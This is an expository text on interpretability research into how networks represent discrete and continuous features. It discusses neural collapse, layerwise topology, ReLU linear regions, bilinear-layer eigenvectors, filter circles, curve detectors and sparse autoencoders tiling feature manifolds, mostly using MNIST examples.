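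Their method has two stages. The first computes an ordinary sparse code α. The second multiplies it by a matrix P to give a shorter list of coordinates,

β = Pα.

Each column of P gives one atom's position on a map, so the atoms serve as landmarks and the active ones locate the image. For instance, suppose five atoms represent slants of −30°, −15°, 0°, 15° and 30°. A stroke at 20° activates the fourth atom with strength 2/3 and the fifth with strength 1/3. If P has a single row containing the five slants, then β = 15 · 2/3 + 30 · 1/3 = 20, which recovers the continuous angle.

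In practice the slants aren't given, so Chen, Paiton and Olshausen learned P from video by requiring each frame's coordinates to lie close to the midpoint between those of the frames before and after it. A further constraint keeps P from mapping everything to one point. With 4,000 atoms and 200 coordinates for patches of natural video, α changed erratically from frame to frame, while β changed much more smoothly. They could also approximately reconstruct the video from β, so the smoothness did not come from throwing away the detail.

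An image patch with several edges has to be described by several points on the manifold rather than one, which requires more coordinates. In the example, strokes at −15° and 15° together give β = 0, and so do strokes at −30° and 30°. Adding a second row to P, with the weights 30, 15, 0, 15 and 30, distinguishes the pairs because it gives 30 for the first and 60 for the second. In a test on a flat disc with 300 landmarks, two coordinates were enough to locate one point, and 21 were enough to recover the approximate positions of four. The number of edges in this description is discrete, while the position and angle of each edge are continuous.

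Chen, Yun and colleagues (2022), in *Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform*, demonstrated the method on points along two intertwined spirals before applying it to digits. They assigned every point to its nearest landmark and then learned P so that nearby landmarks received similar coordinates. Some coordinates were constant along each spiral and showed which spiral a point was on, while others changed steadily along the spirals and showed where on its spiral the point was. The same procedure recovered both a category and a continuous position, without a built-in mechanism for switching between the two. It could separate the spirals because there was a gap between them.

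For MNIST they cut each image into overlapping patches of 6 by 6 pixels and represented each patch by a single atom from a dictionary of up to 65,536, the sparsest code possible (k = 1). MNIST has no video, so they counted patches within three pixels of each other in the same image as neighbours, and gave neighbouring patches similar coordinates. They then averaged the coordinates over small areas of the image and classified each digit by its nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 99.3 percent, although the representation was learned without labels.

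Accuracy was still 98.8 percent with only four coordinates per patch instead of 32, and it was 98.3 percent with three and 97.1 percent with two. The method scales every patch's coordinates to length one, so four coordinates have three degrees of freedom. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that the patches lie close to a three-dimensional manifold. Three dimensions would be about right for a piece of stroke that can vary in angle, sideways position and thickness. But accuracy declines gradually, with no sharp break at four coordinates, and how well the coordinates identify digits is only indirect evidence of dimension. The estimate also applies to small patches, and a whole digit consists of many patches and can vary in more ways.

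One atom per patch works for MNIST because a small patch usually contains little more than one piece of a stroke. Chen and colleagues found that a code with several active atoms worked better for colour photographs, where a patch can combine several things. Bhalla and colleagues later tried a related idea on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes. They found that they could recover the shapes from a sparse autoencoder's units even when the units did not capture them cleanly.

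## What a digit classifier keeps and discards, layer by layer

A classifier could discard a digit's slant and thickness altogether, unlike a model that has to reproduce the digit. On MNIST, the last hidden layer nearly does this if training goes on long enough. Earlier layers discard less, and networks trained for other tasks can keep much more.

### Ten points in the last layer

Engineers often continue training a classifier after it names every training image correctly, because the objective still rewards greater confidence. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what this extra training does to the last hidden layer. They named the result *neural collapse* and described four properties that become more exact as training continues:

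1. The representations of all training images in a class shrink towards the average for that class.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, approach equal lengths and equal angles, with the angles as wide as possible.
3. The weights that compute the score for a class come to point in the same direction as its average.
4. The network comes to choose whichever class has the nearest average.

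The angle for ten digits follows from a short calculation. Let m₁ to m₁₀ be the class averages, measured from the overall average and scaled to length one. If the digits are equally common and the averages equally long, the ten vectors sum to zero. The squared length of that sum contains ten products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and 90 products of two different vectors, each equal to the cosine of the angle φ between them:

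0 = ‖m₁ + … + m₁₀‖² = 10 + 90 cos φ.

So cos φ = −1/9, and the angle is about 96.4 degrees. No ten directions can be further apart on average, because a lower average cosine would make the squared length of their sum negative. With three classes, the same calculation gives a cosine of −1/2, or 120 degrees, which is the angle between arrows pointing from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners. The ten averages form the nine-dimensional counterpart of that triangle.

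The fourth property follows from the second and third. The squared distance from a representation h to a class average m is ‖h‖² − 2h·m + ‖m‖². When all the averages have the same length, only the middle term differs between classes, so the class with the nearest average also has the highest score.

If the collapse were complete, every 7 in the training set would land on the same point, whatever its slant. The 7s would no longer form a surface, and the layer's output would take only ten values across the training set, one for each digit. The layer would also no longer reflect which digits look alike, since the average 4 would be exactly as far from the average 9 as from the average 0.

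Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of network on 5,000 MNIST images per digit for 350 passes through the data. All four properties strengthened well after the networks had almost stopped making training errors. Test accuracy rose over the same period, from 99.32 to 99.71 percent for one network and by 0.05 and 0.16 percentage points for the other two. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the team tried 25 learning rates and kept the run with the best final test result.

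### How small the remaining variation is

The usual measure of the first property compares two covariance matrices, Σ_W for the variation within classes and Σ_B for the variation between class averages:

NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C,

where C is the number of classes and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that also works for matrices without an ordinary one. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units on MNIST. In the last hidden layer, NC1 fell from 1.25 before training to 0.004 at the end.

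The ten digit averages span nine dimensions, so an NC1 of 0.004 means that the variance within a digit is, on average, 10 × 0.004 / 9 = 0.0044 times the variance between digits. Taking the square root gives a ratio of distances, 0.067. Images of the same digit therefore spread about a fifteenth as far as the averages of different digits, whereas before training they spread slightly further than the averages.

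The averages were spaced less regularly. Their deviation from the ideal arrangement, where zero is a perfect match, fell only from 0.70 to 0.27. Even so, the network disagreed with the nearest-average rule on fewer than one image in a thousand.

NC1 measures variation only within the nine dimensions that the class averages span, because the pseudoinverse ignores every other direction. In a layer of 4,096 units, slant could vary widely in the other 4,087 dimensions without raising NC1. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) uses a ratio without that restriction, dividing the size of each class's overall spread by the size of its average. On MNIST the ratio was about 0.00075, so at least in that network, the variation had not simply moved into other directions. The same paper found that full collapse does not occur in larger settings.

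### Pieces and holes in earlier layers

Collapse develops gradually with depth. In the MNIST networks of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, NC1 decreased from one layer to the next, and it decreased at every layer during training. We can also follow a digit through a network by counting the pieces and holes in its cloud of representations.

Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, described shape using *Betti numbers*. The zeroth Betti number is the number of separate pieces, the first is the number of holes like that of a ring, and the second is the number of hollow spaces like the inside of a ball. To get a shape from a finite set of images, they joined points within a chosen distance of one another, then counted the pieces, holes and hollow spaces in the result.

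They first reduced each MNIST image to 50 numbers. Their networks had ten layers, mostly of ten units, and learned to tell the 0s from all other digits. At the finest of three scales, the total number of pieces, holes and hollows in the cloud of 0s fell as follows:

| Activation function | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 525 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 30 | 9 |
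| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 182 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 525 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Naitzat and colleagues attribute the differences to ReLU's ability to fold a space. ReLU sends every negative number to zero, so points that were far apart can end up together. Tanh squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1 but, in exact arithmetic, keeps different numbers different. In practice, rounding in a computer can merge them.

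The starting count of 525 features probably reflects the sample more than handwriting. The team used a third of the test set, and that third contains only about 330 images of a 0, so there were more features than images. The input had six features at the middle scale and already had only one at the coarsest. Distances also change between layers. If a layer halved every distance, more points would connect at a fixed scale even though the shape was the same.

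*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined the artificial datasets from the 2020 study with a method that measures actual changes in topology. It reproduced the rapid fall in the ordinary counts of pieces and holes, but found that the topology itself changes much more gradually. The early layers seem to twist the data so that pieces and holes only appear to have gone.

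These counts also cannot show whether the network preserves slant. A curve of 0s at different slants and a single point are both one piece with no holes, so a count of one piece is consistent with either view.

Distances within and between digits bear on the question more directly. Shine, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear reconfiguration of network edges, topology and information content*, followed them while a network with two hidden layers of 100 units learned MNIST over 100,000 passes through the data. They projected the activity of the whole network onto the few directions in which it varied most. For roughly the first ten passes, the digits overlapped heavily. Images of the same digit then moved further apart, and only later did they draw together while different digits separated. (The main text describes this late contraction, but one figure caption links the highest accuracy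 to larger distances within digits as well as between them.)

During training, the information that single units carried about the digit rose at first in both hidden layers. It later fell in the first layer but kept rising in the second, where the activity also had fewer dimensions. Shine and colleagues suggest that units in the first layer specialise in pieces of evidence that the second layer combines. These specialised units have to respond to where strokes lie and how they lean, so the first layer probably keeps information about style longer.

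### Regions in which the network is linear

Even where slant varies smoothly, a ReLU network handles it in steps that are, in a sense, discrete. Each ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. As long as no unit switches, the whole network computes one linear formula plus a constant. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed describing networks by the regions where this holds. These regions are polytopes, shapes with flat sides, and each has a code that lists which units are on.

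Two units are enough to show how this works. Let g run from 0, for a 4 with an open top, to 1, for a 9 with a closed one. Unit A outputs ReLU(g − 0.3), unit B outputs ReLU(0.7 − g), and the score for "9 rather than 4" is 2A − B:

| Closure g | Unit A | Unit B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | off | on | g − 0.7 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | on | on | 3g − 1.3 |
| 0.7 to 1 | on | off | 2g − 0.6 |

As the gap closes, the image passes through three regions. The score's slope changes at each border, but the score doesn't jump, because the neighbouring formulas both give −0.4 at g = 0.3 and 0.8 at g = 0.7. The classification changes from 4 to 9 at g = 0.43, inside the middle region, where neither unit switches on or off. The borders between regions therefore need not be the borders between digits. With thousands of units, the many small changes of slope can approximate a smooth curve.

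Black and colleagues expected the two kinds of border to be related. They tested this on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, by counting the units whose state differed between two images and dividing by the distance between the images' representations. Borders were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but grew in later layers, and was absent from an untrained network. Another prediction held only in part, because when they scaled a representation up, the predicted class often changed in places with few borders.

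They presented regions as an addition to directions. Some directions kept a consistent meaning across many regions in both InceptionV1 and a small language model. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units, and they had no method for breaking a region down into features that people could understand separately.

More recently, *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only the sign of each unit in a network's last hidden layer to classify images. For a ReLU unit, the sign means on or off. Each test image was classified by finding the training images with the most similar sign patterns. Across 540 networks trained on MNIST and two sets of colour photographs, this method was about as accurate as the full network, as long as the network was large. Neural collapse does not explain the result, because NC1 in these networks was still above 1.

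They also disturbed the networks directly. In a network trained on photographs of house numbers, reversing 20 percent of the signs reduced accuracy to chance. Replacing the size of every activation with a random number, while keeping the signs, lowered a ReLU network's accuracy by about 36 percentage points. The comparison favours the signs because the researchers restored the correct signs at every layer in the second test but let the errors spread in the first. The results still show that the pattern of signs contains much of the information the network uses to classify.

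A binary pattern can still record a continuous property. If 59 units switched on one by one, a degree apart, as a 7 tilted from −30° to 30°, the pattern would give the slant to within a degree. Black and colleagues argue similarly that a code confines the representation to a small region, so much of the information about size survives. The sign code's success shows that on/off states are enough to name the digit, but it doesn't show that the network has discarded everything else.

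### Single images as features

The most extreme discrete feature would be present in only one training example. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) reports such features in the small networks that Elhage and colleagues had used to demonstrate superposition. The inputs had 10,000 possible features, each absent 99.9 percent of the time, and the network had to compress them to two numbers.

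With few training examples, the network gave each example its own direction, and the directions pointed to the corners of a regular polygon. With many examples, it represented five of the underlying features as a pentagon and mostly left out the rest. The pentagon began to appear at about 5,000 examples, or about 20,000 in a replication by Adam Jermyn. At dataset sizes in between, neither arrangement was clear and the error on new data rose. Superposition works well for memorising because features that each represent a single image are never active together, so they cannot interfere with each other.

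The paper's main experiments use artificial data, but Olah added a small test on MNIST in a comment. For each training image i with representation hᵢ, it computes

Dᵢ = max over v of (v·hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v·hⱼ)²,

where v can be any direction and the sum runs over all training images. The value is 1 if some direction responds to that image alone, and 1/n if the image can do no better than share a direction equally with n − 1 others. In a classifier with 512 hidden units, most images had similar values, but a few had values almost 100 times higher. Those tended to be strange-looking digits. In the discussion *Paper: Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Olah suggested that the network might handle them as hard-coded special cases.

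Marius Hobbhahn's follow-up, *More findings on maximal data dimension*, gives good reason to doubt this. Hobbhahn obtained nearly the same curve of values on MNIST, but both the curve and the ranking of the images were much the same for a randomly initialised network as for a trained one. An untrained network cannot have memorised a digit, so the high values probably reflect how unusual the images are. Without normalisation, for example, digits with a lot of ink stood out. Misclassified training images were also spread fairly evenly over the range.

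A reader of the original paper asked for the same curve on images the network had not seen in training. If unusual digits among them score as high, memorisation cannot be the cause. In the artificial setting, single training images clearly act as features when examples are scarce. The evidence for this from MNIST is still weak.

### What may survive the collapse

Collapse is never complete in a real network, and the small variation that remains can still carry information. If a layer shrank the surface of 7s to a thousandth of its size without otherwise changing it, the surface would keep its shape and intrinsic dimension, and a second network with large enough weights could still recover each 7's slant. The slant would have little effect on the classifier's own output, because its final weights line up with the class averages and variation at right angles to those averages doesn't change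 the result.

It is uncertain whether the remainder is that orderly. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto split the images of each digit into two random halves, computed the correlation between every pair of units in a layer for each half, and compared summaries of the results. Correlations do not depend on the size of the variation, so they can reveal structure too small to noticeably affect NC1. By the end of training on MNIST, the summaries for the two halves differed 81 times as much in the last hidden layer as they had before training.

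If the slants still formed an orderly surface, only smaller, the correlations should have been similar in both halves. The result is therefore some evidence against such a surface, though a few unusual images could also explain the difference by dominating the correlations once most of the others have almost no variation left. The researchers used only one random split per training run and did not test whether slant or thickness could be recovered.

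Some units also behaved much like discrete features. At the end of training, about 60 percent of the units in the last hidden layer were silent for every training image of at least one digit but active for some other digit. For an average digit, 26 percent of the layer was silent, up from 19 percent before training. ReLU may be responsible, since it easily produces exact zeros, but the team did not try other activation functions.

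All these measurements use training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse does not carry over to test images in a network trained on small colour photographs. New 7s may therefore keep more of their spread than the training 7s do. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves a limit on the gap between the variation in the training images and that in the whole population. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images per class, so halving it takes four times as many images.

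Collapse also depends on the length of training. According to the same work, it can proceed on a separate timescale from the training loss, so a low loss is not a reliable sign of it. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) looked for collapse in image and text classifiers trained for a standard number of steps and found no strong evidence of it on any of four datasets. The MNIST experiments, with 300 or more passes through the data, are therefore a poor guide to networks that stop training earlier.

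A different task can preserve the variation even after extensive training. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model that learned to match photographs of organisms with text giving their biological classification. Differences between individuals of the same species survived, in directions perpendicular to those that separate the species. The model has to distinguish far more species than it has dimensions (768), and its class representations come from text, so related species can start out close together. Keeping such differences can also be useful later. The 2022 study of collapse found that, in some settings, networks that had collapsed further did worse when reused for another task.

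## Reading a digit classifier's weights directly

A network's weights are fixed after training and determine its output for every possible image, whereas measurements of its activations depend on the images used. Weights are hard to interpret in an ordinary network because its ReLU units switch on and off, so the network applies a different linear formula in each of a vast number of input regions. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training digit classifiers whose units multiply instead of switching.

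### From products to squares

A *bilinear layer* applies two linear maps to its input and multiplies the results unit by unit:

g(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Bx).

Unit k therefore outputs (aₖ·x)(bₖ·x), where aₖ and bₖ are the k-th rows of A and B. The score for a digit, say 7, is a weighted sum of these products, with weights pₖ:

score = Σ pₖ (aₖ·x)(bₖ·x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σ pₖ aₖbₖᵀ.

Q is a square table with one entry for every pair of inputs. The entry for inputs 1 and 2 and the entry for inputs 2 and 1 both multiply x₁x₂, so replacing each with their average leaves the score unchanged and makes Q symmetric. Every symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ of length one, with real eigenvalues λᵢ, such that Q = Σ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ. Substituting this into the score gives

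score = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)².

Each eigenvector is a pattern, and its term depends only on how well the input matches that pattern. The terms add up exactly to the original score, whereas a sparse autoencoder leaves a reconstruction error.

Two pixels are enough for an example. Take a single unit with a = (3, 1), b = (1, 3) and p = 1. Its output is

(3x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 3x₂) = 3x₁² + 10x₁x₂ + 3x₂².

The two off-diagonal entries of abᵀ are 9 and 1, which average to 5, so Q has 3s on the diagonal and 5s off it. Its eigenvectors are v₁ = (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 8, and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −2.

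| Ink in the two pixels | 8(v₁·x)² | −2(v₂·x)² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| 0 and 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| 1 and 1 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The first pattern is a stroke covering both pixels. The second is an edge between them, which lowers the score by the same amount whichever side has the ink. Halving the ink in both pixels of the stroke cuts its score to a quarter.

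In the MNIST classifiers, a linear map first turns the 784 pixels into a few hundred numbers, which the bilinear layer takes as input. Because that map is linear, Pearce and colleagues could turn each eigenvector back into an image.

### The patterns behind each digit

Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues for each digit are far from zero. The pattern with the largest positive eigenvalue usually shows either a curve segment typical of the digit or something like a prototype of the whole digit. For the 5, the first two positive patterns match the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two match the bottom of the digit. Negative patterns tend to mark strokes that would turn the digit into another one. For example, the leading negative pattern for the 4 covers a stroke that would most likely make it a 9.

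In the companion paper *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only the ten largest eigenvalues per digit, counting positive and negative together, and lost less than 1 percent of accuracy. A hundred patterns therefore account for nearly all of the classifier's accuracy. The leading patterns are also fairly reproducible, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between models of the same size from different training runs.

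A pattern that can be described can still mislead when read alone. The three images that most strongly activated the leading positive pattern for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative pattern for horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels what they add to the score for 1. A badly drawn 5 matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well, and the classifier got it right only because the negative patterns lowered the score for 5 the least.

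Training conditions change the patterns. Without regularization, the patterns were speckled and had large values near the border of the image, where pixels rarely contain ink. Adding random noise to the inputs of every layer removed the border values and raised accuracy from 98.05 to 98.34 percent. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, cleaned the patterns up further but eliminated the gain in accuracy. The effect of noise on the number of patterns is less clear. Pearce and colleagues write in the main text of the larger paper that more noise leaves fewer important eigenvalues, but the measurements in their appendix show that the number rises with noise and falls with weight decay.

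The border values are a sign of overfitting that is visible without running any test images. Pearce and colleagues confirmed that the patterns in the weights, including those at the border, affect the output by building an adversarial mask, a fixed pattern that causes errors when added to any image. For a model trained without noise, they restricted the mask to border pixels that contain ink in less than 1 percent of images, and it still pushed the model towards the wrong digit they had chosen. For a model trained with noise, a mask covering the whole image caused many more errors than the same mask with its pixels shuffled.

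In a further test, the researchers knew the correct rule in advance. They trained a bilinear model to detect whether an image resembled either one particular 1 or its negative, with black and white swapped. The weights had one large positive eigenvalue, whose pattern matched the chosen 1 in its positive part and the negative image in its negative part. The method recovered the rule, but this rule suits it unusually well because squaring the match gives a pattern and its opposite the same score.

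### Slant inside a squared term

A discrete feature, as defined at the start, is zero for most inputs. A term λ(v·x)² is zero only when the image x is exactly at right angles to the pattern v, and otherwise its size changes gradually with the image. The classifier has no unit that switches on for a 7, but it does have a short list of patterns, most of which a person can describe, and this is much of what the discrete view predicts.

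The square also affects how such a classifier can handle a continuous property. Recall the made-up half circle of 7s,

x = d₇ + cos(3θ)·u + sin(3θ)·v,

where θ is the slant. A term with the pattern v, "leaning right", contributes λ sin²(3θ). This is the same for a 7 leaning 30° left as for one leaning 30° right, and zero for an upright one. If another term has the pattern u and the same eigenvalue, it contributes λ cos²(3θ), and the two add up to λ at every slant. Two terms can thus recognise the entire curve of 7s while ignoring where on it a 7 lies. When the eigenvalues are equal, any other perpendicular pair in the plane of u and v would serve just as well, so the plane is meaningful and the individual patterns are not.

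Something like this may happen with real 1s. In the companion paper, Pearce and colleagues observed that the positive and negative parts of one eigenvector for the 1 resemble 1s with different slopes. They count this as a limit on interpretability, because one pattern has two meanings. The observation would fit equally well with a single axis of slant that has a left-leaning 1 at one end and a right-leaning 1 at the other. Two slopes are not enough to show which interpretation is right, because an axis would also have to account for the slopes in between.

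Shifting the training images gives better evidence that a continuous property lies behind some of the patterns. When Pearce and colleagues moved the digits by up to seven pixels in each direction during training, the same stroke appeared in several eigenvectors at different positions, and more eigenvectors became important. The number of important eigenvectors therefore depended on how widely position, a continuous property, varied. The eigenvectors for one digit must also be perpendicular, so they cannot cover a range of slants with many similar, overlapping strokes, as the units of a sparse code can.

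### A circle of small filters

For years, most image classifiers were convolutional networks, which begin by sliding small filters across the image. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels has nine weights, so it is a point in nine-dimensional space. Carlsson and Gabrielsson (2018) found in *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning* that these points form a circle when networks learn MNIST.

In *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) trained 100 networks to about 99.0 percent accuracy and collected the 64 first-layer filters of each, 6,400 in all. They gave every filter a mean of zero and the same overall size, and kept the 1,920 in the most crowded parts of filter space. They then counted the pieces and holes in this set over a range of scales, and found that one piece and one loop persisted. The filters along the loop detect edges at gradually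 changing angles.

A simple formula approximates these filters. If x and y are the column and row of a weight, each −1, 0 or 1, then the weight is

x cos θ + y sin θ.

At θ = 0, the filter's left column is −1, its middle column 0 and its right column 1, so it detects a vertical edge. At θ = 90°, the rows take these values instead, and the filter detects a horizontal edge. Every filter on this circle is a weighted sum of those two, so the circle lies in a plane and two directions describe the whole family exactly. The circle's intrinsic dimension is still one, because the filters differ only in their angle.

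The result depends on discarding 70 percent of the filters. Carlsson and Gabrielsson justify this by arguing that a few outliers can otherwise completely change the apparent shape. The result also depends on pooling 100 networks. A single network has only 64 filters in this layer, so the circle shows that training can produce an edge at any angle, with each network containing a finite sample of those angles. In the second layer, the circle was very weak even among the densest tenth of 204,800 filters.

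Results from larger networks partly ease the concern about pooling. In VGG16, a single network trained on photographs, Gabrielsson and Carlsson found that the circle was the dominant shape in eleven of the twelve layers with enough filters to examine. Earlier work had found the same circle among common 3 by 3 patches of natural photographs, so the networks probably learn it from edges in their training images.

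### Curve detectors in a larger network

*Curve Detectors* describes ten curve-detecting neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, the photograph classifier in which Black and colleagues counted regions. Each neuron responds most strongly to a curve at one orientation and gradually less as the curve turns away from it, and together the ten cover every orientation. They are sparse, as the discrete view predicts, with each active at only about 10 percent of positions in an image, but their responses also overlap, as one expects of units that tile a manifold. *Curve Circuits* (2021) traces how the network's weights build these neurons and reproduces their behaviour in a network with weights set by hand. Weights can therefore be read directly in an ordinary network, at least for one well-chosen family of units.

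The ten neurons leave gaps between their preferred orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network and found atoms that closely matched the known neurons and new ones that filled several gaps. The autoencoders split one neuron, which responded to curves at two very different orientations, mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a third atom that still responded to both. As Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the third atom's strongest response shrank and the other two atoms' strongest responses grew, so the third atom's double response was probably partly a fault of the autoencoder.

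Gorton presents the new atoms as features that had been hidden in the neurons. But orientation varies continuously, so a list of curve detectors has no natural end. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) explicitly groups such atoms when they are rotated copies of one another. A curve feature matches itself only after a 360° rotation, while a line feature does so after 180°.

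Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced the separate atoms with blocks, which are groups of directions that switch on together and can then take any combination of values. One block of 16 directions stayed active for curves at every orientation. To find its shape, they rotated an artificial curve through 360° and split the block's response into modes. The first three modes, which go round a circle once, twice and three times per full turn of the curve, held 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance. A flat circle like that of the MNIST filters would have all its variance in the first mode. The curve manifold still has intrinsic dimension one, but it bends through at least six dimensions.

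Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate atoms are an artefact of the sparse autoencoder, not part of the network. This is persuasive for the atoms, since one block replaced them. It does not show that the ten neurons are an artefact, because they are the network's own units and the next layer applies a separate weight to each one's output. InceptionV1 computes with a small set of tuned units that jointly represent a continuous orientation.

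### Ordinary layers and language models

Purely quadratic layers are rare in practice. Many current language models use a similar layer, SwiGLU, which passes one of the two linear maps through a smooth nonlinear function before multiplying. Removing that function leaves a bilinear layer, which performs only slightly worse. In small language models that Pearce and colleagues trained, SwiGLU needed 6 percent fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear layer, and with equal training time the two performed almost equally well. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) found that the bilinear layer fell further behind in some settings, and proposes a modified layer that performs as well as SwiGLU while keeping readable eigenvectors.

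Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, the 1.1-billion-parameter language model TinyLlama, by gradually removing its nonlinear function while continuing to train it. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the change.

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) trained an ordinary ReLU network on MNIST and fitted the linear and quadratic functions that came closest to its outputs. The quadratic function accounted for over 95 percent of the variance in the outputs, and its leading eigenvector for the 3 came to resemble a 3 during training. They used the linear function to find the ten directions in the images that mattered most. Removing four of them cut the real network's accuracy to below 50 percent, and removing all ten reduced it nearly to chance, although people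 could still read the digits. But the fit assumes that images come from a mixture of Gaussians, which describes MNIST unusually well.

For language, Pearce and colleagues needed meaningful outputs to decompose, and took them from sparse autoencoders. One such feature, in a model with 33 million parameters, responds to negations such as "not" and raises the probability that the next word is positive, such as "good". To become active, it needs both a negation and other features that favour a negative next word, such as "bad". Its two dominant eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, which fits, because a plain product of two inputs is the difference of two squares:

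x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

In models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors approximated most features with correlations above 0.75. These correlations depended heavily on the autoencoder, however. Training it sixteen times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error hardly changed. Using autoencoders also makes the analysis depend on a dataset again, which reading the weights was supposed to avoid.

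Deeper models are also harder to read, because each eigenvector in one layer has its own set of eigenvectors in the layer before. A two-layer digit model of width 300 has up to 90,000 patterns per digit. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) avoids writing out all these patterns by keeping the layers' weights separate, and uses those weights to compare whole bilinear language models, including their attention layers. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only three substantial attempts to explain models with such tools, and notes that bilinear layers impose the structure that makes them readable.

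Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, put the squares in the interpreting tool instead. Their autoencoder describes the activations of ordinary language models, including Qwen 3.5, with units that compute (w·x)² or weighted sums of such squares. One squared unit covers a direction and its opposite, where a standard sparse autoencoder needs two atoms. A sum of squares can respond to an ellipsoidal region, so a single unit can cover a curved family of activations. Allowing sums lowered the reconstruction error, and one unit selected as an example responded to years and arranged them in a visible shape. Autoencoders with different built-in assumptions learned different dictionaries but recovered the same subspace of the activations, so the subspace is better evidence about the model than any one dictionary.

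## Sparse autoencoders applied to curved representations

Ordinary sparse autoencoders can also produce different dictionaries for the same shape, even a circle, which a single angle describes completely. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 atoms on points from a circle of radius one. Four atoms are enough to reconstruct every point, because two perpendicular axes with an atom at each end cover the plane. With more atoms, each atom was active on a shorter arc, and the total loss fell slightly.

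### The cost of lying between two atoms

The loss falls because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose n atoms of length one stand at equal angles around the circle. A point that coincides with an atom needs only that atom, at strength 1. The worst-placed point lies midway between two neighbours, at an angle of π/n from each, and uses both at the same strength a. Each atom contributes a·cos(π/n) in the direction of the point, and the sideways parts cancel. Exact reconstruction therefore requires 2a·cos(π/n) = 1, so the total strength is

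2a = 1 / cos(π/n).

At an angle φ from the midpoint, the total is cos φ / cos(π/n). Averaging this over the whole circle gives (n/π)·tan(π/n).

| Atoms | Total strength at midpoint | Average total strength | Average saving per added atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.273 | – |
| 8 | 1.08 | 1.055 | 0.055 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 1.006 | 0.003 |
| 48 | 1.002 | 1.001 | 0.0002 |

The total cannot fall below 1, so tiling the circle with more atoms soon reduces it very little. Once there are many atoms, doubling their number removes about three quarters of the remaining excess over 1. A trained autoencoder also tolerates small reconstruction errors when they lower the penalty, so its loss will not match these figures exactly. But the pattern fits the experiment, in which the circle could take dozens of atoms before the loss levelled off.

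### When tiling crowds out rarer features

Michaud and colleagues treat training as allocating each atom to where it reduces the average loss most. An on/off feature of length one adds 1 to the loss whenever it is present and has no atom. With an atom, it adds only the penalty weight λ. If λ is 0.1, the atom reduces the loss by 0.9 for each input that contains the feature.

When the number of atoms on the circle grows from 4 to 8, each added atom lowers the loss by about 0.0055 per input that contains the circle. An autoencoder therefore gains more from adding one of these atoms than from learning a feature over 165 times rarer than the circle. For the next 16 atoms, the other feature has to be about 2,900 times rarer, and for the 24 after that, about 50,000 times rarer. A common circle can displace some rare features, but this soon stops as the circle gets more atoms.

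A sparse autoencoder can use many more atoms on a manifold with more dimensions. For some high-dimensional spheres, the loss levelled off only after at least 10,000 atoms. To study the effect on a whole dictionary, Michaud and colleagues assumed that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n atoms falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features discovered grows more slowly than the dictionary. In one simulation with a single manifold among discrete features, a dictionary of 100 million atoms contained atoms for only 3 million features.

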